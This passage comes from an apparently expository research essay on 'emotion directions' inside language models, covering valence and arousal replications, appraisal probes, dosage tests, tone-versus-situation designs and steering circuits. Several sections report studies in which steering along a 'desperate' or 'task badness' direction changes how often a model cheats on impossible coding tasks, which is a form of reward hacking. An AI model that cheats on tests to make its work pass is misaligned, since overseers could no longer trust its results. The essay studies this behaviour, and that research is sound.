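|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic's study) | About 1,200 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 1,200 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

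The valence result holds across models from three developers, in a model with no assistant training, and with as few as nine stories per emotion. In Gemma 2 27B, the first component runs from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened". It accounts for 26.7 per cent of the variation, almost exactly the same share as in Claude.

Differences in method make the exact figures less comparable. Hollowell fixed the layer in advance and used 1970s ratings of 45 emotion words. The ETH team used a newer set of ratings and reported the best of 31 or more layers, which tends to produce higher figures. Hollowell's 95 per cent interval for valence, 0.54 to 0.85, includes every valence figure in the table.

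Arousal replicates less reliably than valence. The ETH team had each model read stories by both models, and both showed much stronger arousal patterns with Gemma's stories, so the difference comes from the stories rather than the model reading them. Hollowell doesn't count a correlation of 0.67 as a replication, though it is close to Anthropic's 0.66. The pattern appeared only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. *Gemotions*, an independent replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, also found that valence was the first component at every layer tested, but its second component ran from "stubborn" and "vindictive" to "serene" and "peaceful", which is closer to hostility than to arousal.

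### Why valence and arousal can't decide between the readings

All three readings predict this arrangement, so it doesn't show that the model has something like human emotions. If the directions record evaluations, those for emotions about good outcomes should be close together. If they record tone, the same directions should be close together because cheerful prose differs from gloomy prose. If they drive behaviour, the directions for emotions that lead people to act in similar ways should be close together.

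In the invented example, if we swap the threat and tone numbers for every emotion, "desperate" changes from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0) and "calm" from (−2, −1, 0) to (−1, −2, 0). The directions then mostly represent tone. Every length and every angle between emotions stays the same, so the principal components give the same map, and its correlation with human ratings doesn't change. We therefore can't distinguish the two models with any analysis that uses only the distances between emotions.

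Much of the map comes from word choice alone and doesn't require the model to understand the stories. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which is the same in every context. Hollowell built emotion directions from these embeddings alone, which amounts to averaging the words in the stories and ignoring their order. The resulting map correlated 0.48 with human valence ratings, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The correlation with arousal ratings was only 0.18, and most of the arousal structure seems to come from the model's layers.

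The directions also overlap heavily with positive and negative sentiment. Khan and colleagues estimated a separate sentiment direction from labelled tweets and found that between 57 and 67 per cent of its squared length lay within the space spanned by their eight emotion directions, compared with about 1 per cent or less for random directions. An experiment that steers with "desperate" should therefore also test whether steering towards plain negativity has the same effect.

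The arrangement of emotion directions is also a poor guide to behaviour, since two models can have nearly the same arrangement and act quite differently. Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which scored at opposite ends of a compliance test. Qwen gave way easily on what it claimed to know but followed procedures inconsistently, and Llama did the reverse. Yet the similarities among emotion directions in one model correlated at 0.81 with those in the other.

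### Taking out the emotion words

A direction that responds to "I am furious" may be responding to anger or to the word "furious". Many datasets used to study emotion in language models can't separate the two, because their texts name the emotion. The stories used to extract the directions above reduce this problem by leaving out the emotion's name. But Hollowell's check covered only the name and its obvious variants, and a story about fury can contain many other angry words.

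*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), published in April, is a set of 480 short texts. A clinical psychologist wrote 192 of them, each conveying one of eight emotions through events alone, without naming the emotion or using a close synonym. Each of these has a neutral partner of about the same length, with the same characters, setting and objects. In one text, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals. In its partner, the fund has grown by 4 per cent and the brother co-signed the account. Subtracting the model's activation on the neutral text from its activation on the emotional one leaves mainly the effect of the betrayal.

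Keeman checked the texts with simpler tools. A standard list of emotion-related words matched slightly fewer words in the emotional texts than in the neutral ones. An existing emotion classifier rated the emotional texts as more emotional than the neutral ones, but it identified the right emotion only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent on texts that contained emotion words.

The pairs are not perfectly matched, however. The emotional texts contain more words for bad events, such as "died" and "violations", and a direction could respond to those words. The rhythm can also differ. The betrayed father's story ends in short, repetitive sentences ("He picked up the phone. He put the phone down."), while the neutral version ends in one long sentence about a spreadsheet, so an agitated tone can remain even after the emotion words are removed.

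In an earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) used a smaller version of this set, with 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts. Keeman trained linear classifiers on the activations of six Llama and Gemma models. The classifiers separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1, and reached that level between 9 and 38 per cent of the way through the models. Identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed was harder. Scores were 1 to 7 per cent lower than on texts with emotion words, with the largest drops in the smallest models.

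This is good evidence that the models detect more than emotion words. Keeman also tested whether the emotional texts stood out only because they were more vivid. The same classifier gave 24 vivid but unemotional narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional texts.

This result is much weaker evidence for the appraisal reading. The neutral texts have nothing at stake, so a classifier could succeed by detecting theft, death and injury as topics, without any evaluation of what they mean for someone's goals. The early layers make this explanation more plausible but don't prove it. The result would also fit the view that emotion directions are proxies for kinds of situation.

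Two other features of the study limit what it shows about a direction like "desperate". Keeman's classifiers could use any part of the activation, so their success doesn't show that the information lies along an emotion direction. Keeman also prompted the models to name the emotion in each text, which may have caused them to compute information they otherwise wouldn't have.

Keeman's results suggest that it is better to build directions from texts without emotion words. Classifiers trained on such texts had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 when tested on texts with emotion words, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 when the training and test texts were swapped. Training without emotion words transferred better in every model, presumably because a classifier that can rely on the word "furious" learns less about what makes people furious.

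### Sparse features

Researchers can also look for emotion-like directions without choosing the emotions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. These directions are called sparse features. Because the training uses no emotion labels, danger and agitated prose could end up as separate features, whereas an average over "desperate" stories would blend them.

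In practice, researchers still rely on labels when they decide which features are emotional. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the features that became active when a model processed emotion words and their associates, such as "joy" and "joyful". For 26 emotions in English, this gave 8,249 features, about half of a dictionary of about 16,000. This selection is broad, and because it is based on emotion words, it can't distinguish an emotion from its vocabulary.

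In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used a stricter method on seven open models. They gave each model texts in which people described their own emotional experiences and asked which emotion the text implied. For each of six emotions, they kept the features that were most active on texts with that label. They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the model's score for the emotion word changed. They discarded features that affected all six emotions about equally, which left about 250 features per model, or roughly three per layer for each emotion.

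Their results show structure that a single direction can hide. Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust was spread over many weak ones, some of which it shared with anger. In some models, disgust split into one group of features for physical contamination and another for people who violate social norms. An averaged "disgust" direction would fall between these two groups, like the "fear" direction in the earlier example of danger and rejection. Joy sometimes split too, into pleasure in company and pleasure in achievement.

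Shu and colleagues also compared how well the two approaches improved the models' recognition of emotions. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models averaged 0.60 without intervention, 0.66 when steered with emotion vectors, and 0.70 when the strength of the sparse features was adjusted. In some models, steering with emotion vectors also harmed ordinary text prediction more than adjusting the sparse features did.

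The comparison is weaker evidence for sparse features than it first appears. The researchers used labelled examples to tune about 250 settings for the sparse-feature method, one multiplier per feature. On one of two outside datasets, emotion vectors did better in five of the seven models. The task was only to name emotions in text, so the results don't show which method would be better for predicting or changing what a model does.

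Sparse features are probably most useful for inspecting a direction such as "desperate". A researcher can calculate the direction's cosine similarity with each feature, then read the texts that activate the closest ones. If some respond to danger in any tone and others to frantic prose on any subject, the direction is a mixture like the one in the invented example. This works only if the features are less mixed than the direction, which isn't guaranteed. Shu and colleagues chose features for their effect on the model's answer, and the effects were largest in the last layers, where a "fear" feature may do little more than prepare the model to write the word "fear".

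## Testing whether the direction responds to the situation

If the "afraid" direction represents an evaluation, its reading score should depend on what a situation means for someone's goals. Danger, vocabulary and tone usually change together in emotional stories, but researchers can separate them by keeping the wording nearly constant and changing what it means. They can also keep the event constant and change one appraisal of it, such as who caused it or whether anyone can still fix it.

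### The dosage test

Anthropic's researchers varied only the dose in a message where a user says they have taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice. They measured the reading scores immediately before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell.

The dosage test gives better evidence than a high score on a frightening story, because the words around the dose stay the same, while a story's vocabulary alone can often identify its emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged older word vectors, which ignore context as Hollowell's embeddings did, over the words of each story. The stories came from a replication of Anthropic's method and could not use the emotion's name or synonyms. The averages still separated each of 12 emotions from the other 11 with a mean AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88. This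 may be because the stories contain many other words that often appear near the emotion's name. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate", for example, describes a jobless man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him.

The number does change, though, and "afraid" might rise with any large number. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, checked this in three open models. They repeated the Tylenol prompt with nine doses from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, added prompts about ibuprofen and cough syrup, and wrote a matching prompt in which the user has walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps. An average of word vectors would change by about the same amount whether the number counted milligrams or steps. A model that evaluates the danger should respond much more to the milligrams. The quantity to look at is therefore a difference between two differences:

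(Tylenol at 9,000 − Tylenol at 1,000) − (steps at 9,000 − steps at 1,000)

Suppose "afraid" rises from 0.5 to 1.7 with Tylenol and from 0.4 to 0.6 with steps. The difference between the two increases is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, whereas a simple average of the words would give roughly zero.

In all three models, the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues plotted rose with the drug doses and stayed nearly flat for steps. Their selection method weakens this evidence. They searched 1,036 directions, plotted the two in each model that rose most for drugs relative to steps, and compared these with a single random direction. The largest of a thousand random values usually lies about three standard deviations above the average, so the best two of 1,036 random directions would be a fairer control. Choosing their fear-to-calm direction in advance would have made a stronger test.

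Even a perfect version of this experiment could not show whether the direction represents an appraisal of danger or preparation for a worried reply. The experiment measures the direction just before the model starts writing, and a good reply to someone who has taken 9,000 mg of Tylenol will sound alarmed. A model that had only learned to answer such messages in a worried tone would produce the same curve. Preparation for a worried reply would fit Anthropic's description of emotion directions as "local".

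A researcher could hold the reply constant by asking the model to answer only with the number of words in the message, which is the same at every dose, and keeping only the cases where it does so. If activation along the "afraid" direction still rises with the dose, an alarmed reply is a less likely explanation, though the model might begin preparing a warning it never outputs.

It would also help to vary the danger while keeping the number the same. Taking 9,000 mg of Tylenol in an hour is dangerous, but the same amount spread evenly over a week is well within the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day. The two messages could differ by one word, "hour" or "week", and a score that tracks danger should be much lower for "week".

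### Changing one appraisal at a time

Suppose a shared file has disappeared from a project. A researcher can keep the loss the same and vary who deleted the file, or whether a backup exists. If appraisal theory applies to the model, blaming a colleague should raise activation along the "angry" direction, blaming oneself should raise "guilty", and having a backup should lower "desperate". Changing an unimportant detail, such as the folder's name, should make no difference.

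*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) tests four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, on 432 short scenarios along these lines, but it examines only the models' answers, not their activations. The researchers wrote each scenario as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people agree to cooperate and either can betray the other. They varied the outcome, whether a character saw it as fair, and whom the character held accountable, then asked the models what the character felt. The models chose from six emotions, and their choices matched the predictions of appraisal theory in 52 to 58 per cent of cases. Their ratings of how strongly the character felt each emotion depended mostly on outcome and fairness, and hardly at all on accountability.

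Some models, such as Gemma 7B, gave high anger ratings whenever the text described an outcome as unfair, regardless of the outcome. They may simply associate the word "unfair" with anger. Stating an appraisal in the text is a problem because it adds words with emotional associations of their own. Researchers can avoid some of this by giving only the facts that make an outcome unfair, or they can leave the text unchanged and alter the appraisal inside the model.

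### Appraisal directions

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., February 2025) was the first direct attempt at this. It used crowd-enVENT, a set of 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Each writer described an event that had made them feel a given emotion, then rated it from 1 to 5 on a list of appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and how much somebody else caused it ("other-agency"). For example, "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled fear and rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

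The researchers asked ten open models to pick the emotion in each of these texts from the dataset's 13 labels. The models agreed with the writers about 40 per cent of the time or slightly more, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers and about 7 per cent for guessing. The rest of the study uses only the texts each model got right, at least 2,700 per model, so its conclusions apply to the clearer cases.

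Tak and colleagues first trained linear classifiers, or probes, at every layer to identify the emotion from the activation at the last token, just before the model answered. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy stopped improving around layer 10, and the other models showed a similar pattern. They then copied activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another, to see whether the second answer would change to match the first. Copying the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, worked best in the middle layers. When the task was to name the first word of a sentence, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers don't determine the answer in every task.

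Next they trained a separate probe for each appraisal. It predicts the writer's rating from the activation x:

predicted rating = v · x + b

Here v is the appraisal direction and b is a constant. In crowd-enVENT, writers who felt angry tended to report that someone else caused the event and that it was unpleasant. A direction for other-agency may therefore also point toward unpleasantness. To isolate each appraisal, the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along any combination of the other appraisal directions.

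With just two appraisals and two numbers per activation, let the pleasantness direction be (1, 0) and the other-agency direction be (−0.6, 0.8). The part of other-agency that lies along pleasantness is (−0.6, 0), and subtracting it gives:

(−0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Scaled to length 1, this is (0, 1). Adding it raises the score for other-agency and leaves the score for pleasantness unchanged.

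Tak and colleagues added these isolated directions to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, or subtracted them, and recorded how the emotion labels shifted across all the texts. The results were clearest around layer 9.

| Change to the activations | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | Anger |
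| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasantness, less other-agency | Pride, with no joy |
| Less pleasantness, less other-agency | Guilt and fear, with no anger |
| More pleasantness, less predictability | Surprise, replacing pride |

Appraisal theory predicts these results, including the combinations. Pride and joy are both pleasant, but people feel pride about things they did themselves. General disruption is unlikely to explain the results, because adding a direction favoured different emotions from subtracting it. In early layers, however, adding pleasantness sometimes made joy and pride less common, and in late layers the changes had much less effect.

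It is less clear that the model uses appraisals to work out emotions. The ratings and the emotion labels come from the same writers and are closely related, so a probe trained to predict other-agency could succeed partly by detecting anger. Adding the probe's direction would then push the model directly toward the word "anger". Removing the other appraisals doesn't remove this overlap with the emotion. A researcher could test for the overlap by checking whether the probe still predicts other-agency when every text is about anger. Tak and colleagues say that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that the emotion may come first.

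There is a related trap for anyone who repeats the experiment with reading scores. Let w be an emotion direction, z an appraisal direction and β the strength of the push. The emotion's new score is:

w · (x + βz) = w · x + β(w · z)

If w · z is 0.3 and β is 5, the score rises by 1.5 immediately because the directions overlap. This rise is not evidence either way about whether the model derives fear from lack of control. The researcher has to measure "afraid" at a later layer and subtract the rise that this overlap would produce there, or make the two directions perpendicular before starting.

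Later work has repeated parts of the study in other models, with results that don't fully agree. Across the six models Keeman tested with the same prompt format, the best layer for identifying the emotion ranged from about halfway through the model to the last layer. Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them. This made the models better at naming the emotion, regardless of which emotion the source text contained. The copied activations seem to have carried a signal that something emotionally important was happening, rather than a particular emotion. In appraisal terms, such a signal is closer to relevance than to blame or control.

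### Changing the prompt and changing the activations

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) also changed appraisals in *CAREBench*, but in the prompt. They collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events. The people involved explained in their own words how the event related to their concerns and goals, how certain it was, how much control they had, and who was responsible. They then gave 22 appraisal ratings and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five outside readers did the same from the story alone.

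The researchers picked cases where the person and a reader disagreed about an appraisal, such as when the person felt in control but the reader thought they weren't. They gave each model the story with the person's explanation, then with the reader's. If a model uses the explanation properly, its predictions should move in the same direction as the human ratings. The appraisal ratings predicted by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-9B moved this way for most appraisals. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, a model trained for counselling, responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMa, a model trained on emotion data, hardly responded at all.

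The less responsive models could still name emotions quite well. On negative emotions, Llama had an F1 score of 0.60 and PsyLLM 0.59, compared with 0.64 for Claude and 0.56 for the human readers. A model can evidently get the emotion right without being very sensitive to the appraisals behind it. All six models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, and did better on whether an event was relevant. Yeo and Jaidka found a similar weakness on accountability, and it fits Keeman's copying result.

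Changing the prompt can show that the answer depends on the explanation, but not which direction carries the information, because the change can affect everything the model computes. It also adds new words. When Sun and colleagues had six models use appraisals the models had written themselves, all six became less accurate on negative emotions, and the researchers noticed that the models tended to write in exaggerated emotional language. Changing the activations leaves the text alone and targets one direction, but it may put the model into a state that no real text would produce.

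CAREBench made no changes to activations, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work. Their stories would suit an experiment that changes both the prompt and the activations. A researcher could swap the explanation in the prompt, check whether the score along the "control" direction changes, then reset that score to its earlier value while leaving the new explanation in place. If the predicted emotion also moves back, the model was using that direction to predict the emotion from the explanation.

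### Steering the emotion a model sees in a face

Photographs remove one complication because they contain no emotional prose. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for six emotions from models that accept both text and images. They extracted separate directions from stories, photographs of faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. While a model processed a new photograph of a face, they added an emotion direction, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, at the tokens that represent the image.

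In Qwen3-VL-8B, this changed the emotion the model chose for 47 per cent of the faces, averaged over the six emotions, but changed the gender it chose for only 2 per cent. Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect on the probabilities of the emotion words. Deleting the part of the activations spanned by the six directions impaired the models' emotion recognition much more than a random deletion of the same size did. Ordinary recognition therefore seems to depend partly on these directions.

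The gender comparison makes it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model's ability to process the image. But it probably exaggerates how selective the effect is, because gender is often more obvious than emotion in a photograph, and a confident answer is harder to change. A better comparison would use a property that the model identifies with as little confidence as emotion, such as approximate age in faces where it is hard to judge.

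Xing and colleagues also steered the models with directions extracted from stories. These worked about as well as the directions extracted from images, even though the two directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. What the stories and photographs share is enough to change how a model interprets a face, so the story directions can't consist only of features of prose. But a smile shows what somebody feels without showing why, and a model can recognise it without evaluating anything.

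Steering with fear or anger also made the models more likely to call an image dangerous, and steering with happiness made them more likely to call it safe. That looks more like an appraisal, although the close association between the words "fear" and "dangerous" might be enough to explain it.

### Whose situation is it?

In most of these experiments, the model judges somebody else's emotion. Tak and colleagues asked about the writer of a text, Sun and colleagues about the person in a story, and Xing and colleagues about a face. An observer can make these judgments without being affected by the event. For the appraisal reading to explain why a model under pressure behaves differently, the direction must also respond to the model's own situation, meaning its task and the obstacles in its way.

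The dosage test falls in between. In the prompt, the user says they feel "really great", so a rising "afraid" score doesn't reflect the user's stated mood. It might reflect the danger to the user as an outsider would see it, or the assistant's concern about its own response. Anthropic gives other examples in which the direction doesn't match what the user feels. "Loving" becomes active before a sympathetic reply to a sad user, and "surprised" when the user mentions an attached contract that isn't there. "Desperate" becomes active in a long coding session when the model detects that it is using up its token budget. In that last case, there may be nobody else whose desperation the model could be representing. These individual examples don't show how often the direction represents the assistant's emotion rather than somebody else's.

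The directions can follow a story character and then return to Claude, so a researcher needs to know which speaker the model is representing at each token. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse features that distinguish speakers in Gemma-3-4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four assigned characters, including a janitor and a dog, and also wrote stories. The emotion in a message was directed at the model or concerned either the user or a third party.

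Of the features that passed the researchers' filters, the ordinary assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 with the assigned roles at the three layers they examined, but only one, seven and four with the story characters. Playing a role therefore seems to involve much of the same machinery as being the assistant, while writing about a character mostly doesn't. Strong emotion from a user could also activate features of role-play and fiction when nobody had asked for either, and the model's replies then became theatrical. An emotion score may therefore reflect a performance even in an ordinary conversation.

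Danilov and colleagues don't show whose emotion a given direction represents. They kept only features that were active in at least 40 per cent of the samples at a given token position, or 60 per cent for the pronouns "you" and "I". Their messages covered 25 emotions, so this filter would remove a feature that responded to just one emotion, since it would be active in only about 4 per cent of samples. The features they kept could still help check which speaker is active when activation along the "desperate" direction rises.

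Another option is to ask the model about itself. In *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's judgements about other people may reflect stereotypes about them and don't directly show how the model represents emotion. They gave seven models 308 everyday scenarios, asked which emotion would result, and had the models rate each scenario on 16 appraisals. The answers broadly matched appraisal theory; anger, for example, was most strongly associated with being treated unfairly. But the scenarios were hypothetical and taken from human life, so a model could answer in the first person while still describing how a typical person would react.

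A more direct test is to put the user and the assistant in different situations at the same time. The user might be panicking about an exam while the assistant's task goes smoothly, or chatting cheerfully while the assistant's code keeps failing.

| User | Assistant's task | "Desperate" if it follows the user | "Desperate" if it follows the assistant's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panicking | Going well | High | Low |
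| Cheerful | Failing repeatedly | Low | High |

The failures should appear as plain test results. Scherbakov and colleagues built a suitable setup, in which a coding agent works on a version of Anthropic's list-summing task and receives only ordinary test output. They tracked many directions as the agent alternated between editing and testing. They chose the tokens and layers to plot by looking for the clearest contrast between the two activities, and they call the resulting curves descriptive.

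Their setup could also test whether the direction responds to how much control the agent has. The agent has a command for giving up, but the first time it uses the command, it only gets a request to try all the alternatives. At the start of each run, a researcher could give the agent a message. In half the runs, the message would say that giving up ends the task immediately and without penalty. In the other half, it would be equally long but irrelevant. If the failed tests are the same in both halves, a direction that represents a lack of options should have a lower score when the agent knows it can stop.

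## Testing whether the direction is a marker of style

The style reading is that a direction extracted from angry stories may only control how angry the model's prose sounds. If so, activations would still score high on the direction before the model writes angry text, and steering with it would still make the output angrier. Neither result therefore shows that the direction is involved in evaluating a situation or choosing what to do.

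The extraction method can't settle whether the direction is a marker of style, because it also works for styles unrelated to emotion. Two years before Anthropic's study, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch et al., 2024) applied essentially the same method to restaurant reviews sorted into positive and negative, Reddit comments sorted by emotion, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. Finding a vector for Shakespeare's style doesn't show that the model has an Elizabethan outlook on life.

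Konen and colleagues also steered a small model, Alpaca-7B, while it answered 99 questions. Its answers to open questions took on the target sentiment, but its answers to factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, showed no notable change in sentiment. We would expect this result if steering changed only the tone, but the researchers did not measure whether the factual answers stayed correct.

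Even a change in behaviour is compatible with the style reading, because a language model acts by writing words. A reply that opens with "I can't" usually turns into a refusal, and one that opens with "Here" usually turns into help. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that such words differ in valence and arousal, so steering along those dimensions makes some openings more likely than others. They call this "lexical mediation". When they stopped the model from updating its scores for these words during a reply, refusals became much rarer, whereas doing the same to random words made no difference. They don't claim that emotion steering affects behaviour only through such words. But if it can do so, a researcher who wants to reject the style reading has to show that the change in behaviour doesn't depend on the wording.

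### Crossing tone with situation

To separate tone from situation, a researcher can write texts that pair each tone with each kind of situation, including a calm report of a disaster and an agitated report of good news.

| | Calm tone | Agitated tone |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | The last test failed. No attempts remain, and submissions close in four minutes. | No, no, NO! It failed again! Four minutes left and not one attempt! |
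| Good outcome | The last test passed. Two attempts remain, and submissions close in four hours. | Wait, wait, it PASSED! Four hours left and I've still got two attempts! |

Suppose the average "desperate" scores over many such sets are 1.6 and 2.4 in the top row and 0.4 and 1.0 in the bottom row. The effect of the situation is the difference between the rows, and the effect of tone is the difference between the columns:

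situation: (1.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 − (0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.3

tone: (2.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 − (1.6 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7

This invented direction responds to both tone and situation, and more strongly to situation. A direction that responded only to tone would have a situation effect close to zero.

Capitals and exclamation marks make good news sound excited rather than desperate, so a stricter set of texts would include some in which the speaker still sounds frantic after the test has passed ("please, please let this be real"). Readers should also rate the tone of every text, because a flat account of a catastrophe can be more chilling than a hysterical one.

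As in the dosage test, the score may also reflect the text the model predicts will come next. After a calm announcement that no attempts remain, the model may predict shouting. A high score for the calm report of failure therefore counts against the style reading only if the model's continuation would also be calm. The researcher can check this by having the model continue each text and asking readers to rate how calm the continuations are, or can make shouting unlikely by placing the text in an automatic log.

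### Removing the tone

The same four sets of texts provide a tone direction. Because each tone appears equally often with good and bad outcomes, the outcomes cancel:

t = average of agitated texts − average of calm texts

After scaling t to length 1, the researcher can take it out of the emotion direction v:

v′ = v − (v · t)t

In the earlier example, where the first number stood for threat and the second for agitated tone, the "desperate" direction was about (0.89, 0.45, 0). If t is (0, 1, 0), then v′ is (0.89, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0) after rescaling. Steering with v′ adds threat without adding tone. If cheating rises as much as it did with the "desperate" direction, but readers find the prose no more agitated than without steering, tone wasn't responsible. If the direction is instead a marker of style, steering with t alone at the same strength should produce most of the increase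 in cheating that "desperate" produces.

If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, tried to sharpen four emotion directions by removing the component they shared. Steering towards "angry" then produced angry speech less often than no steering did. The shared component evidently contained much of what made the voice sound angry. The "sad" direction, which overlapped little with the shared component, barely changed. Removing tone from a "desperate" direction could likewise remove most of the desperation.

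The risk of this grows with the overlap. If v and t have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the remainder has only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the original squared length. Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies any estimation error in it by about 2.3. Before steering with v′, a researcher should therefore check that it still separates bad outcomes from good ones in new texts. If it doesn't, its failure to change behaviour is uninformative.

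Removing tone from the activations, rather than from the direction, also needs a fair random comparison. Deleting a random direction changes almost nothing, because it overlaps so little with most activations. Khan and colleagues therefore measured how much each random deletion changed the activations, then deleted only enough of the emotional part to cause the same amount of change. On tweets, they had found that deleting the emotional part did more harm than random deletion. On sentences from film reviews, the difference shrank to about 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They conclude that the results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

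Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, applied similar arithmetic to cheating. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly, and took the difference as a "task badness" direction. They then split this direction into a "mood" part, within the space spanned by 53 emotion directions, and a remainder. Subtracting either part made the model cheat less often on an impossible coding task, and at equal strength the mood part had the larger effect. Subtracting a random direction had no effect.

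The remainder still had an effect after the researchers removed everything along the emotion directions, which is some evidence against emotional tone explaining the whole effect. But emotion directions mix tone with evaluation, so we can't tell from the split how much of the mood part's larger effect came from tone. Repeating the split with a tone direction like t would address that question.

### Emotion circuits

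In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a model produces emotional prose. They used 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told Llama 3.2 3B to respond to each of the 480 events in one of six emotions. The tone therefore varied independently of the situation. For example, the model had to reply angrily to news that a brainstorming session had gone well.

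For each event, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over the six emotions and subtracted that average from each activation to remove the effect of the event. They then averaged the remainders for each emotion to get the emotion directions, which they call "context-agnostic". A sceptic could fairly call them tone directions, and they could serve as t in the removal test. But they may partly reflect the emotion word in the prompt, because the instructions named the emotion and a classifier could tell the six apart perfectly from the first layer onwards.

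Adding these directions across ten layers made the model reply to new events in the target emotion 91.22 per cent of the time, even when it was given no instruction about emotion. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 68 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer contains neurons, which write fixed patterns into the activation, and attention heads, the units that make up its attention step. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they wrote along the emotion direction, and heads by how far the reading score fell when each was switched off. Switching off the top two to four neurons per layer sharply lowered the score, and switching off many more had relatively little further effect. The pattern was similar for attention heads.

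This evidence is limited because the test is partly circular. If a researcher selects neurons because they write along a direction, switching them off will almost inevitably lower the score along that direction. The generated text is a better test. The researchers combined the top neurons and heads across all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion. When they boosted a circuit's activity, the model expressed the target emotion 99.65 per cent of the time, compared with 98.96 per cent when they told it which emotion to use.

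The results were much less consistent in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Steering worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 per cent for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made negative emotions harder to induce. Boosting the circuits at double strength raised the average success rate to 66 per cent. The selected neurons again mattered far more than random ones, but the difference was less clear for attention heads. Switching off one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129 points, compared with 62 to 153 points for the selected heads.

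These success rates measure tone and are not evidence about decisions. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and was told to decide whether the "STYLE" matched the emotion and to focus on "tone/attitude, not content valence". The model being tested was asked only to write up to two sentences about an event, not to make a choice. A 99.65 per cent success rate is therefore excellent evidence of a mechanism for tone, which is what we would expect if the direction is a marker of style.

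The measured effects on decisions are less reliable. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered small models with emotion directions while they played games about trust, sharing and conflict. Some Qwen models' decisions shifted the way emotions tend to shift people's decisions. Gemma models' decisions changed about as much as the average model's, but the changes hardly resembled the human pattern. In a game about escalating a conflict, several models showed a weak effect or the opposite of the expected one.

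### Separating affect from content

Another way to isolate tone is to have the model answer the same question twice, once neutrally and once emotionally. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called EmoVec. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios for each of eight emotions. In one scenario, someone discovers that their partner has spent much of the emergency fund. For the emotional answers, the researchers asked for a "clearly expressed emotional style". Subtracting the neutral answer's activation from the emotional answer's activation cancels most of the content the two answers share.

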